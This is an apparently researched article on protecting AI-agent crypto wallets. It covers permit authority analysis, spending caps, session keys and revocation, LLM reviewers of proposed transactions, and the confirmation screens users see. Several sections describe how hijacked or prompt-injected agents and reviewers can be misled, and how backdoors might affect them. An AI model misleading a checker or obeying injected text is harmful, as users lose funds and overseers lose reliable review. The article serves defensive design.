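| Permit2 one-time signature | The spender, unless extra signed data fixes it | Up to the signed maximum, once | The signed deadline |
| ERC-3009 authorization | The user | The signed amount, once | The signed end time |
| Delegation | The delegate, unless a rule fixes it | Everything in the account, unless a rule caps it | Until the user revokes it, unless a rule sets an end |

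An allowance normally shrinks as the spender uses it. But many tokens treat the largest possible number as unlimited and never reduce it.

The extra data in a Permit2 signature, called a witness, protects the user only if the spender's contract enforces it. Permit2 checks that the user signed the witness, but the spender's code interprets it, so a contract could accept the signature and pay an address other than the one in the witness. Uniswap also warns about routers that accept any valid Permit2 signature without checking who submitted it, because an attacker can then redirect the funds.

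### A $25 coffee payment

*Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi et al., 2026) gives the example of a person who asks a shopping agent to buy a coffee subscription from a merchant called Bean & Byte. The agent may spend at most $25 in USDC on the Base network, by Friday. It asks the wallet to sign a permit with the merchant's payout address as the spender, exactly 25 USDC as the amount and Friday as the deadline. Everything the wallet displays matches the request, and a simulation shows no balance change.

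Once someone submits the permit, however, the allowance has no end date. A thief who steals the merchant's key a month later could use it to send the buyer's 25 USDC to any address. You et al. suggest that the wallet describe the permit as "anyone holding this can send up to 25 USDC to any address, forever". This isn't strictly accurate, because anyone can submit the permit but only the holder of the merchant's key can spend the allowance.

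The buyer can't lose more than $25 this way, and the allowance is gone once the merchant collects the payment. The danger is greater if the agent abandons the permit and pays another way, because the merchant can still collect a second 25 USDC months later.

You et al. also tested a looser definition, which counts a transfer to an address chosen by the merchant as a payment to the merchant. One argument for this definition is that the merchant can send its earnings anywhere, so the buyer needn't care which address receives the money. The permit still fails under this definition because the allowance lasts beyond Friday.

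An ERC-3009 authorization avoids both problems. It pays 25 USDC to the merchant's address, and the USDC contract rejects it after Friday. USDC supports both formats, so the agent could have requested this one instead.

### Authority closure

You et al. call the user's limits a mandate. A series of transfers satisfies a mandate *M* if every transfer uses the specified chain and token, goes to a payee in the approved set *Y* and happens within the time window from *t*₀ to *t*₁, and if the amounts add up to no more than the cap κ.

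The authority closure of a signed object σ, written Auth(σ), is the set of all series of transfers out of the user's account that someone holding σ could cause without another signature from the user. The object respects the mandate if

Auth(σ) ⊆ ⟦*M*⟧,

where ⟦*M*⟧ is the set of series that satisfy the mandate. In other words, there must be no way to use the signature that breaks the user's limits. The definition assumes that the agent, the merchant and any intermediary may all be dishonest. They can delay a signature, try it repeatedly or split the amount. A simulation tests only one member of this set, usually the expected payment.

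Listing every possible series would take too long, so the researchers wrote a checker called Closure that computes their outer limits. It is about 230 lines of ordinary Python, uses no language model and usually takes a few millionths of a second, so it could run inside the guard.

1. Closure identifies what kind of object the wallet is about to sign and which contract will act on it.
2. It looks for that contract in a registry of known code. From the contract's rules and the signed values, it works out a footprint: the chain, the token, the possible recipients, the largest total, and the earliest and latest times for a transfer.
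3. It makes five comparisons. The chain and token must match the mandate, every possible recipient must be an approved payee, the total must not exceed the cap, and the times must fall within the window.
4. If all five succeed, the wallet can sign. Otherwise Closure refuses and reports which comparisons failed, so the agent can request something narrower.

The coffee permit's footprint is 25 USDC on Base, to any recipient, at any time from now on, so it fails on recipient and time. The ERC-3009 authorization has the same chain, token and amount, but it can pay only the merchant and expires before the deadline, so it passes. If Closure doesn't recognize a contract, it assumes that whoever uses the signature can choose the recipient.

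You et al. prove that an object can satisfy this kind of mandate only if it fixes the recipients, caps the total and limits when the transfer itself can happen. An approval or ordinary permit therefore fails no matter what values the agent fills in, as does a Permit2 signature without a witness that the checker recognizes.

This strictness suits payments but would block the approval that comes before a 1,000 USDC swap. A smart-contract wallet can run the approval and the swap together and cancel both if an allowance remains, as in Ghosh's design. An ordinary account that sends two transactions should approve exactly 1,000 USDC. If the swap fails, the allowance remains, and the guard should retry the swap soon or remove the allowance.

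### Results on 2,130 signed objects

The researchers generated 2,130 objects of 13 kinds. Some were correct, and others contained one of 22 mistakes or manipulations, such as a look-alike payee, an amount with the wrong decimals or an unlimited allowance. The researchers ran 62,979 short attack programs against the objects on a local test chain. These programs submitted signatures late or more than once, changed recipients and spent leftover allowances. For 1,680 of the 2,130 objects, at least one program moved money in a way the mandate prohibited.

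| Check | Accepted, of the 1,680 that broke the limits |
|---|---|
| Simulation of the expected payment | 840 |
| Simulation that also refuses anything that leaves an allowance | 630 |
| Displayed payee, amount, token and chain match the mandate | 570 |
| The same, with a displayed expiry inside the mandate | 295 |
| Address allowlist with matching amounts and no unlimited allowances | 646 |
| Closure | 0 |

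Closure also accepted all 450 harmless objects, whereas the allowlist wrongly rejected 108 of them.

Combining the field check with the allowlist would still have let 265 bad objects through. Ninety of these resembled the coffee permit, with correct details but a spender who could choose the recipient. The others became valid too early, slightly exceeded a limit or authorized the same payment twice. In one case, the user's limits ended about 46 hours after signing, but an attack program used a permit to take 285.09 USDC almost 32 days after signing.

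Who sets the limits also matters. In x402, a protocol that lets software pay for things over the web, a service called a facilitator checks each payment against the merchant's stated requirements. This check accepted 120 of 780 bad objects when the researchers derived the requirements from the user's mandate, and 690 when the merchant wrote them. A dishonest merchant can ask for the wrong amount and then confirm that the payment matches.

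The tests also show that the signed amount is a poor guide to the possible loss. With realistic balances, a direct transfer for a trillion times the intended amount failed because the wallet didn't have the money, but the same error in an allowance let the attacker take the whole balance. The 90 unlimited allowances cost an average of $2,000 each, which was all the USDC the wallet held on that chain.

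You et al. wrote both Closure and the attacks used to test it, so a perfect score could mean that they overlooked the same problem in both. They tried to rule this out with a fuzzer, a program that generates its own sequences of actions. In a sample of 71 objects, the fuzzer found violations in 49 of the 56 bad ones and in none that Closure had accepted. They also weakened Closure's rules one at a time, and the tests detected 21 of the 22 changes. The other change didn't affect any decision. However, the fuzzer reused some of the researchers' test code. Nobody has measured how often real agents request such signatures.

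In a more realistic trial, the researchers added Closure to the standard x402 software and successfully made a 25 USDC purchase on a local chain. When a merchant then asked for 26 USDC, Closure blocked the payment before the wallet signed it, although the software's own limit was 40 USDC.

### What Closure assumes

Closure relies on the contracts in its registry behaving as their source code specifies. The registry, like the guard's address book, should record the version it describes of each upgradeable contract, such as USDC.

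The wallet must also translate the user's request correctly. Closure can confirm that a payment goes to an approved address, but not that the address belongs to Bean & Byte. Google's AP2 protocol has this gap because its signed records of a request list merchants and amounts in ordinary currency rather than blockchain addresses and token units.

A direct transfer may wait in the mempool after the user signs it, contrary to another assumption, that it runs immediately. An ordinary transfer also has no expiry. The researchers therefore advise wallets to refuse direct transfers when the user has set a deadline, and to use a format such as ERC-3009 instead.

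The proof also assumes that the user has no other relevant signatures outstanding. Two authorizations for 25 USDC would each satisfy a $25 limit, but together they allow $50. An agent could easily cause this by retrying a payment that seemed to fail, because a new ERC-3009 authorization normally gets its own random number and the original stays valid alongside it. The guard should apply the limit to the total it has signed for a purchase, and a retry should reuse the original authorization.

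### A limit of $100 a day

A mandate covers one purchase, but a person who uses an agent every day may not want to write one each time. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, Buterin suggests a simpler limit of $100 a day without confirmation, meant to prevent large losses. A hardware wallet normally asks the user to confirm every transaction, so spending without confirmation needs another key or a smart-contract account.

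With a $100 daily limit, an attacker who takes over the agent could steal up to $3,000 if nobody notices for 30 days. If the limit resets at midnight and the theft begins at noon, the loss could reach $3,100, because the 30 days would include parts of 31 calendar days. The same reset would let the attacker take $200 within a few minutes, half just before midnight and half just after. Checking the account weekly would reduce the possible loss to roughly $700. Adding a monthly cap of $500 would limit the loss to that amount each month, even if the user never checked.

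A daily cap protects little if it counts only the money that leaves the wallet. An unlimited approval moves no money, so it would use none of the day's $100, but it could later let the spender take the user's whole balance of that token. A cap on transactions would also miss a permit, because a permit is a signed message. The guard should either require confirmation before signing an allowance or count the allowance's full amount against the cap.

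The user also has to decide whether the cap applies to spending or to losses. A 1,000 USDC swap exceeds a $100 spending cap even though the user gets almost all the value back in ETH. A cap on losses, like Ghosh's session budget, would allow the swap.

### Session keys and smart-account rules

Contracts can enforce a limit without relying on the user's computer. MetaMask's *Advanced Permissions (ERC-7715)* gives the example of a user who lets an application spend 10 USDC a day for a month to buy ETH. The application uses a session account, which has its own key and holds no tokens. A local agent could use the same arrangement. If someone stole the session account's key on the first day, they could take about 300 USDC over the month, but they would not have the key to the main account.

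The main account must be a smart-contract account. An ordinary Ethereum account can become one under the EIP-7702 standard by signing an authorization to install code. The guard should allow these authorizations only for known code, because malicious code could move everything the account owns.

The contracts keep a running total of what the session key spends and cancel any transfer that would exceed the limit, according to MetaMask's *Allowance exceeded*. MetaMask's *Caveats reference* lists other rules that restrict the contracts, functions and calldata a session key can use. One rule limits spending per period, and any unused allowance expires. Another releases money continuously, which avoids a jump in the allowance when a new period starts but lets unspent money build up. At $100 a day, a thief who got the key after a week without spending could take $700 at once.

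A permission that limits whom the agent can pay must also limit which functions it can call. Suppose the user wants the agent to pay only Alice and requires the first value in the calldata to be her address. The token's transfer and approve functions both take an address as their first value, so the agent could also grant Alice an allowance, which would let her send the user's tokens to any address. You et al. therefore recommend allowing only the transfer function and setting a cap and an end date.

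Ethereum's ERC-7715 standard defines how an application asks a wallet for such permissions. The wallet may grant a different amount if the request allows it, so an agent should check the reply to see what the wallet granted. According to the standard, users must trust the wallet to enforce the permissions correctly.

### Who enforces a limit and who can change it

Coinbase offers two kinds of limits, called policies and spend permissions. Coinbase's *Spend Permissions* explains that policies run on the company's own protected hardware and can cover any type of transaction. Spend permissions are enforced by a contract and cover only token spending. The table compares these with other ways to limit an agent.

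| Limit | Who enforces it | Who can change it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in a local guard | A program on the user's computer | Anyone who controls that computer | Malware can rewrite the rule or steal a key stored there |
| Coinbase policy | Coinbase's hardware | Whoever has the customer's access credentials, through Coinbase | The user depends on the company |
| Safe spending limit | A contract | The account's signers | It does not restrict recipients |
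| Coinbase spend permission | A contract | The account's owner can grant or revoke it. The spender can also give it up | It has no setting for the final recipient |
| Session key with MetaMask rules | Several contracts | The account's owner | Anything the rules leave out |
| Separate small account | The chain, because an account cannot spend more than it holds | Anyone who can add money to it | Automatic refills remove the fixed maximum |

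A limit set in a contract remains effective against malware on the laptop only if the key that can raise the limit is stored elsewhere. The wallet should also ask the user to approve any increase.

Safe's *Set up and use spending limits* describes a typical contract-enforced limit. The spender can make transfers within the cap immediately, while larger ones need the account's usual signatures. Each token has a separate cap, so a user who allows 100 USDC and 0.04 ETH a day has allowed a total of $200 a day at $2,500 per ETH.

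Written descriptions of a limit can also be wrong. The code in Safe's *AI agent with a spending limit for a treasury* sets an allowance of 1,000,000 base units, or 1 USDC a day, but the text below it gives the limit as 10 USDC. The wallet should therefore read the limit from the contract and display that number.

A separate small account is the simplest protection. Allowances, permits and delegations that the agent signs apply only to that account, so if the user puts $300 in it, an attacker can take at most $300, even if nobody notices for a year. The user has to refill the account by hand, and transfers from the main account publicly link the two on the ledger. These drawbacks seem acceptable for someone starting with a local agent. A daily cap on the small account can also slow a theft.

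### Revoking a permission

To cancel an approval, the user sets the allowance to zero in a new transaction. The transaction costs gas and takes effect only when a block includes it. If it waits in the public mempool, a thief who controls the spender can see it and pay a higher fee to take the tokens first. Sending it privately reduces this risk. Similarly, when a user changes a Safe limit, the spender keeps the old limit until the new transaction runs.

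Setting the allowance to zero doesn't cancel an unsubmitted permit, because a thief can submit it later and restore the allowance. To cancel it, the user has to use up its sequence number. Lundfall notes that users can invalidate earlier permits by submitting one themselves, so the user could sign and submit a new permit for zero tokens with the same sequence number.

According to ChainSecurity's *Uniswap Permit2 Audit*, Permit2's "lockdown" function sets a list of allowances to zero, and its "invalidateNonces" function cancels signed allowances that nobody has submitted. If a user sets the token's own allowance for Permit2 to zero, Permit2 cannot transfer that token from the user's account, even with a one-time signature, until the user approves Permit2 again.

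ERC-3009 makes the cancellation function optional. If a token lacks it, the user can wait for the authorization to expire or move the tokens to another account. Either the user or the spender can revoke a spend permission, according to Base's *Use Spend Permissions*.

A user can find existing allowances on the chain, but not a signature that nobody has submitted, so the guard should keep a copy of everything it signs and record when each signature expires and how to cancel it. MetaMask has a rule that restricts a delegate to revoking approvals, so an agent can help remove old allowances without being able to spend anything. An attacker who took over this agent could make legitimate payments fail, but couldn't use this permission to steal tokens.

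Expiry by default would help users who forget to revoke allowances. *ERC-8255* (Salem, 2026) proposes a token standard in which every allowance expires within a maximum time set by the token's contract. With the one-day maximum in the draft's examples, the coffee merchant's allowance would end a day after someone submitted the permit. An application could also request an allowance that lasts only for the current block, which would suit a wallet that approves and swaps in one transaction. The spender could still choose any recipient before the allowance expired, and the standard would protect only tokens whose developers adopt it.

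## Using a second model as a checker

Suppose the user asks to swap 1,000 USDC for ETH, and the model buys $1,000 worth of another token that the guard tracks. The price is fair, no allowance remains and the transaction passes every fixed rule, but the user gets the wrong asset. According to ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for Transaction Simulation to Enhance Crypto Wallet Security*, Buterin thinks security should minimize this gap between what the user wants and what the system does.

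A wallet could use a second language model, the reviewer, to check each proposal before the guard signs it. The reviewer could check whether the transaction fits the request, look for signs of known fraud, or build its own transaction from the request for ordinary code to compare with the proposal. MEXC reports that Buterin thinks a language model should never be the only check on whether a transaction matches the user's intent. The reviewer should therefore be able to block a transaction but not override the guard.

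### Judging whether a transaction fits the request

*Auditable LLM Arbiter for DeFi Security* (Yao, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tests whether software can catch transactions that don't match the user's request. For example, a user wants at least 0.50 WETH (ETH in token form) for 1,500 USDC, but the proposed transaction sets the minimum at 0.48, which the exchange would accept. The test uses 18,000 pairs of requests and transactions, built from real activity on Uniswap, CoW Protocol and Compound, a lending application. A quarter of the pairs match. The rest each contain one main fault, such as a different token, a smaller amount or an expired deadline.

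GPT-4o, asked once about each pair, was right 61–69% of the time, depending on the application. Rejecting every pair would have been right for 75% of the whole dataset. Asking GPT-4o five times and taking the majority answer raised its accuracy only to 62–70%. Splitting the review into five steps gave 60–73%, because a mistake about decimals or an address in one step carried over into the next.

The researchers' own system, Arbiter, was right 96% to nearly 100% of the time. It first checks addresses, decimals and formats with ordinary code, and rejects the transaction immediately if a critical check fails. GPT-4o checks only what the code cannot, such as whether the settings contradict each other or the user's stated risk tolerance. But the researchers built both Arbiter and the faults it was tested on, and real mistakes may be less clear-cut. Experts also have to design the checks by hand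 for each application.

The most useful result for a local wallet comes from replacing GPT-4o with open models on the Compound pairs. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Arbiter handled 94% of technical faults correctly but only 49% of deliberate manipulations. With a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it handled 98% of the manipulations correctly. When compressed, the DeepSeek model would fit on a laptop with 24 GB of graphics memory, but each check averaged 41 seconds on a rented server, compared with 12 seconds for the Llama model.

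### What simulation results did to a reviewer

Ghosh tested Claude Opus 5.5 as a reviewer on 60 harmful and 60 harmless cases from the Proof-Gated Signing experiments. Claude read the user's task and the decoded calls, with labels for known addresses, and answered "allow" or "deny". In a second version, it also received the simulated effects.

Both versions prevented 35 of the 60 attacks, while Ghosh's guard prevented 56. The table covers the types of cases where the defenses differed, with five cases of each type.

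| Case | Reviewer | Reviewer with simulation | Ghosh's guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks prevented** | | | |
| Fake pool | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Trade made ahead of a swap with no minimum | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Contract upgraded after the check | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Payment to a thief | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Payment to a look-alike address | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Raised token fee | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Fake bridge | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Slow drain | 0 | 0 | 1 |
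| **Harmless cases allowed** | | | |
| Swap with no minimum | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Expensive swap in a small pool | 1 | 5 | 3 |

Adding the simulation raised the reviewer's approvals of harmless cases from 85% to 98%. The simulation also exposed the fake pools, which paid out almost nothing. But approvals of the upgradeable-pool attack rose from two of five to all five. The simulation ran before the attacker replaced the pool's code, so it correctly showed a fair trade, and the reviewer treated that as a reason to approve. The wallet could reduce this danger by showing the reviewer which contracts are upgradeable and who can change them.

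Without the simulation, the reviewer refused all five swaps with no minimum output that a trader was about to exploit. The allowlist and the simulation with a value policy had approved all five. The reviewer also refused all five harmless swaps with the same setting, which is reasonable because nobody could know in advance which swaps a trader would attack. But it inconsistently approved all five token sales in the raised-fee attacks, where the agent had also set the minimum to zero. A fixed rule against zero minimums would have stopped all of these swaps, but a reviewer may notice risks that nobody has thought to write a rule for.

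Adding this reviewer to Ghosh's full guard would not have prevented any more attacks. The guard missed only slow drains, and the reviewer approved those too. It judged shuffled transactions one at a time, so it could not detect that an agent was making 20 losing swaps in a row. A reviewer with access to the guard's log might do better.

### Looking for known fraud

A transaction can match the user's request and still be fraudulent, for instance because a phishing site tricked the user into making the request. *DeepTx* (Liu, Li and Li, 2025) describes a system that checks for fraud before the user signs. It simulates the transaction and gathers evidence from the contracts' behavior, the gas settings, the code of the web page that created the transaction, and lists of known scam sites and addresses. Several models then label the transaction safe, suspicious or malicious. If the labels differ,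 the system gives each model the others' answers and has it label the transaction again, for up to three rounds. If the labels still differ, the system takes a vote weighted by each model's reported confidence.

The researchers tested DeepTx on 12 phishing transactions and two harmless ones, three times each, with GPT-4o as the default model. Recall, the share of phishing transactions it flagged, was 0.89, or about 32 of 36. Precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 1.00. Two harmless transactions are far too few to estimate how often it would raise false alarms.

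DeepTx's recall fell to 0.22 when the researchers removed the web page's code and the scam lists. An agent that builds its own transactions has no web page to inspect, so it would lose part of that evidence too. The lists may also have inflated the full result, because Scam Sniffer supplied some of both the lists and the test cases. DeepTx sent its questions to OpenAI's servers, so the results don't show how well a local model would do.

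Tests from 2026 suggest that small models have difficulty recognizing fraud from a transaction alone. In *TxBench*, Abdelaziz and Ali (2026) gave four lightweight models the execution records of 193 past transactions, including 91 attacks. They replaced the addresses with placeholders so the models couldn't recognize famous thefts. The models flagged 4% to 43% of the attacks and 2% to 6% of the legitimate transactions. None caught any of the 14 thefts that used stolen keys, because most of those were ordinary transfers. Most of the other attacks exploited flaws in contracts, so the test is only a rough guide to how well the models would detect scams aimed at wallets.

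Other models flag too many transactions. *LLMs as Validators for Cross-Chain Bridges* (Rahman, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of five open-weight models on a Solana bridge with four planted flaws. Gemma-4-31B, the smallest of the five, flagged 87% of the attack records but also about 93% of the legitimate ones. Llama-3.3-70B flagged all 400 records of blocked attacks but only 100 of the 400 successful ones, apparently because it reacted to the error messages. Each model was given the same few sessions 100 times, so the percentages might be quite different for other transactions.

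Reviewing contract code on a local machine is also slow. In *Benchmarking LLM-Based Static Analysis for Secure Smart Contract Development* (2026), a local copy of the open model Devstral Small took about a minute per check, versus about three seconds through a hosted service. In one experiment it flagged 17 of 88 vulnerable samples and 17 of 88 safe ones, which is no better than guessing. In another it flagged 36 vulnerable samples and 25 safe ones.

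Ordinary code can search scam lists stored on the user's computer, which is faster and doesn't reveal the user's plans to anyone. A small model's opinion that an unfamiliar contract looks safe should count for very little.

### Rebuilding the swap and comparing

CryptoPotato reports that Andrey Petrov suggested having a second model rebuild the transaction from the user's goal, then flagging any differences from the proposed transaction. This check relies on a comparison rather than on a model's opinion of the proposal. If the second model never reads the proposal, nothing in the proposal can lead it to approve.

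For the swap of 1,000 USDC, the comparison might find the following differences.

| Part of the swap | Harmless difference | Difference that should stop the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Amount sold | None | 1,000 USDC in one version, 10,000 in the other |
| Recipient of the ETH | None | Any address other than the user's |
| Minimum output | 0.398 ETH and 0.3978 ETH, because the price moved | 0.398 ETH and 0.0398 ETH |
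| Deadline | 20 minutes and 15 minutes | 20 minutes and a year |
| Exchange | Two exchanges in the address book with nearly equal payouts | An exchange outside the address book, or a much worse payout |
| Allowance | 1,000 USDC in both, granted in different ways that both leave nothing over | 1,000 USDC in one version, unlimited in the other |

Comparing the calldata byte by byte would also flag most harmless differences. A wallet could instead simulate both versions and compare their effects on balances, as Pan and colleagues did to score models. When given examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched every value in 42% of single transactions but produced the right effect in 69%.

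The code should also compare recipients, minimums, deadlines and remaining allowances directly, because balances alone do not show a misplaced decimal in the minimum or an unlimited allowance.

False alarms are the main difficulty. If a reviewer builds the right transaction 69% of the time, its version will disagree with nearly a third of correct proposals. GLM 4 32B, which fits on a laptop, would disagree with 36% of them. Typed fields should greatly reduce false alarms, because the proposer and the reviewer would each fill in only the tokens, the amount and the tolerance, and the same code would work out everything else. Most remaining disagreements would come from ambiguous requests such as "swap some of my USDC", and the wallet should ask the user what they meant.

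Petrov would also let the user start from a model's explanation of the transaction instead of stating a goal. That makes the comparison much weaker. If the transaction sends money to a thief and the explanation describes it accurately, the reviewer will rebuild the same transaction, and the two will match. The reviewer should work from the words the user typed before the agent proposed anything.

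Even then, the reviewer can't rebuild "pay the attached invoice" without reading the invoice, so a false address in it would mislead both models.

### How often models make the same mistake

A second opinion is most useful when the two models make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, define false agreement as two models accepting the same false claim. Applied to a wallet with two reviewers, let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of bad transactions that each accepts, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The share that both accept is

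*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose each reviewer accepts 10% of bad transactions. If their errors are independent, both will accept the same bad transaction 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 4.2%.

Gorbett and colleagues measured correlations of this size in 15 open-weight models that judged true and false statements. They used probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. But the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another type of probe, it was higher for different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

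The formula helps explain why changing families made so little difference. In the example, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of bad transactions that both reviewers accept from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one reviewer with one that accepts only 5% of bad transactions reduces it to 2.9%. A more accurate reviewer from the same family can therefore be better than a less accurate one from another company.

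Written answers show the same problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

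Adding more reviewers helps less than expected because their errors can overlap. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9% of those shared answers were wrong. Many of the items were ambiguous even to people, so the models might do better on clear questions about a swap.

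A wallet can stop a transaction when any one model objects, even if the majority approves. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Stopping at any objection would make use of correct minority opinions, but it would also interrupt the user constantly, since models often disagree. Kohli's nine models disagreed on 681 of 1,000 items. For most users, one good model is probably a better checker than a panel.

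### Which kinds of separation help

In Ghosh's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 proposed a deposit to a fake bridge when it was the agent, and it also approved all five scripted deposits of the same kind when it was the reviewer. Another company's model might have approved them too, because the calls look just like deposits to a real bridge.

Checking a transaction twice with the same model can stop more attacks if the model gets different information each time. A wallet that refused everything either version of Ghosh's reviewer refused would have prevented at least 39 of the 60 attacks instead of 35, but it would also have blocked at least nine of the 60 harmless cases.

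The reviewer should not read the web pages, messages or token names that the proposer read, because the same hostile text can manipulate two different models. In the prompt-injection competition, attacks that had succeeded against one model often worked on others. The agent program can start the reviewer in a new session with only the user's typed request, the guard's decoding of the calldata and names from the address book. This adds only running time, and it works even if the user has only one model.

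The wallet should also withhold the proposer's explanation from the checker. Rahman and colleagues found that restoring programmers' comments to the bridge's source code raised correct diagnoses from 24% to 60%, largely because some comments described the missing check. Diagnoses didn't improve for the one flaw that no comment described. A false explanation from a hijacked proposer could probably influence a checker just as much. DeepTx has a similar weakness, because one model's confident mistake may persuade the other models that read it. A wallet with several checkers should collect all their verdicts before showing any verdict to another model.

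Using a checker from a different maker gives some protection against ordinary mistakes and probably more against backdoors. A trigger that one company planted in its own model's weights is unlikely to work on another company's model, although poisoned public documents could affect both. However, a 35-billion-parameter proposer and a 27-billion-parameter checker together need about 31 GB of memory when compressed to half a byte per parameter, so a laptop with 24 GB of graphics memory would have to load them one after the other.

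## Confirmation by the user

The user usually has the last chance to stop a transaction, however many models have checked it. The user may have information that no software has, such as whether a supplier really sent an invoice. That information helps only if the wallet shows what the transaction will do.

Blind signing means approving a transaction or message without being able to read what it does. In the Ethereum Foundation announcement *Clear Signing*, Bruikman (2026) calls it a structural flaw that has contributed to billions of dollars in losses, including the Bybit theft.

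### What the user needs to see

For the swap of 1,000 USDC, a confirmation screen needs four facts.

| What to show | For the example swap | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Assets out | 1,000 USDC | An extra zero or the wrong token |
| Assets in | About 0.3988 ETH, and never less than 0.398 ETH | A bad price, or a missing or misplaced minimum |
| Recipient | The user's own account | A payment to a thief or a look-alike address |
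| Permissions left behind | None | An unlimited allowance, a permit that never ends, or a change in who controls the account |

The guard can fill in this table without a language model. It gets the expected amounts from the simulation, the minimum and the recipient from the calldata, and the permissions from its own rules about what each signature allows.

### The signature experiment

Qin and Duan (2026), in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, surveyed 50 people, 75% of whom had used a wallet for more than a year, about what they look at before signing. While 78% checked the amount and 71% the recipient, few checked when the request expired or which blockchain it was for. Respondents found the names of contract functions hardest to understand. About 64% mainly trusted a familiar wallet or brand, and only 32% relied on contract data they could verify.

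In a second study, 30 people looked at imitation screens from MetaMask, a widely used wallet, and decided whether to sign. They rated an unlimited allowance much riskier than an ordinary one (4.33 versus 2.93 out of 5). Yet 12 signed the unlimited allowance and 13 signed the ordinary one, so a vague sense of danger was apparently not enough to make people refuse.

The main experiment compared the normal MetaMask screen with one that added a panel of explanations, produced by a program called the Signature Semantic Decoder. The program splits a request into fields, matches them with known contract patterns and fills in a sentence template, for example to state that Uniswap may spend up to 100 USDC on the user's behalf. Below the sentence, the panel lists details such as the token, spender and deadline, with a green, yellow or red risk label. Each participant used one version of the screen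 for six requests in random order. The table shows how many signed.

| Request | Researchers' risk rating | Signed, normal screen | Signed, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in to an NFT marketplace | Low | 61.5% | 86.3% |
| Create an NFT | Low | 57.7% | 92.2% |
| Vote on a proposal | Medium | 69.2% | 66.7% |
| Move or swap tokens through a bridge | Medium | 73.1% | 51.0% |
| Grant an unlimited allowance | High | 36.5% | 9.8% |
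| Phishing request | High | 32.7% | 17.7% |

Average accuracy rose from 67.9% to 84.2%. Qin and Duan counted signing a low-risk request or refusing a high-risk one as correct, but did not explain how they scored medium-risk requests, so the individual results are more useful than the average. The explanations made people more willing to sign harmless requests and less willing to sign dangerous ones. But almost half refused the bridge request, and several participants complained that medium ratings came without a reason.

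People who saw the normal screen rated their confidence in their decision about the unlimited allowance at 4.00 out of 5, although more than a third of them had signed the allowance. A wallet therefore can't rely on users to ask for help when they misunderstand a request.

Qin and Duan report 128 participants, but their percentages and several of their statistical tests match only 103 participants, in groups of 52 and 51. The participants could not lose real money, and 66% had a background in information technology, so ordinary users might do worse. The experiment also did not test the effect of wrong explanations, which one participant wrote "would be worse than no explanation".

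The result is still encouraging for a local wallet because the decoder relied largely on templates and published contract interfaces. The guard could therefore explain common requests in a similar way on any laptop.

### TxSum and MATEX

Templates are less useful for transactions that pass through several applications. In *TxSum*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could explain such transactions. They first interviewed 16 users and found that blind signing was common even among experienced users, who relied on rules of thumb such as refusing unlimited allowances. The users wanted a short summary but also thought about a transaction one token movement at a time.

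The researchers therefore created TxSum, a dataset of 187 Ethereum transactions from 2025 with written explanations of all 2,375 token movements. They also built MATEX, a system of four agents that all run on Qwen3-Max, a large model that Alibaba hosts.

1. The first agent reads the transaction's token movements, contract calls and balance changes. It labels the familiar movements and gives each one an uncertainty score.
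2. For the uncertain ones, a second agent looks up the contract's published interface or documentation, or searches the web.
3. A third agent combines the evidence into a summary and an explanation of each movement.
4. A fourth agent compares the draft with the transaction record. If it finds an unsupported claim, the system deletes the text that led to the claim before the third agent tries again. This keeps an early mistake from reappearing in later drafts.

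To measure comprehension, the researchers recruited 20 active users of blockchain financial applications. Each participant studied nine transactions and answered three multiple-choice questions per transaction, on its purpose, an action it included and its main risk. Participants saw three transactions in a block explorer's normal view, three with added explanations from a single agent, and three with explanations from MATEX.

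| Transactions | Explorer only | Single agent | MATEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 88.2% | 94.1% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 64.7% | 76.5% | 88.2% |
| Complex | 35.3% | 52.9% | 76.5% |

The increase from 52.9% to 76.5% applies only to complex transactions and compares MATEX with another AI system. The percentages also fit 17 participants better than the stated 20. With so few people, the true improvement could be much smaller or larger, and the researchers' 95% interval runs from 9 to 38 percentage points.

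In the second test, the same 20 people worked in two groups of ten. Each person decided whether to sign five transactions from real attacks, including the Bybit theft, and five harmless ones. The group with only the explorer refused 18 of the 50 malicious transactions (36%), while the group with MATEX refused 44 (88%). False alarms did not increase, as the explorer group refused 12% of the harmless transactions and the MATEX group refused 8%. The MATEX group identified the actual threat in 72% of the malicious cases, so some people refused for a vague or mistaken reason.

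This test had no single-agent group, so a simpler system might have helped just as much. All five attacks were also well known, so Qwen3-Max may have learned about them in training, which would not help it with a new scam.

One case study is a transaction like the one at Bybit. Such a transaction may move almost no tokens, so a summary of the transfers alone would make it look harmless. TxSum's rules therefore require the summary to mention any change in who controls an account.

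These results do not carry over directly to a laptop. When Peng and colleagues ran MATEX on Llama-3-8B, it accurately explained 50.2% of token movements, down from 73.2%. With Llama-3-70B, which is too large for most laptops, it explained 67.1%. Newer small models would probably do better, but the user tests involved only the large model.

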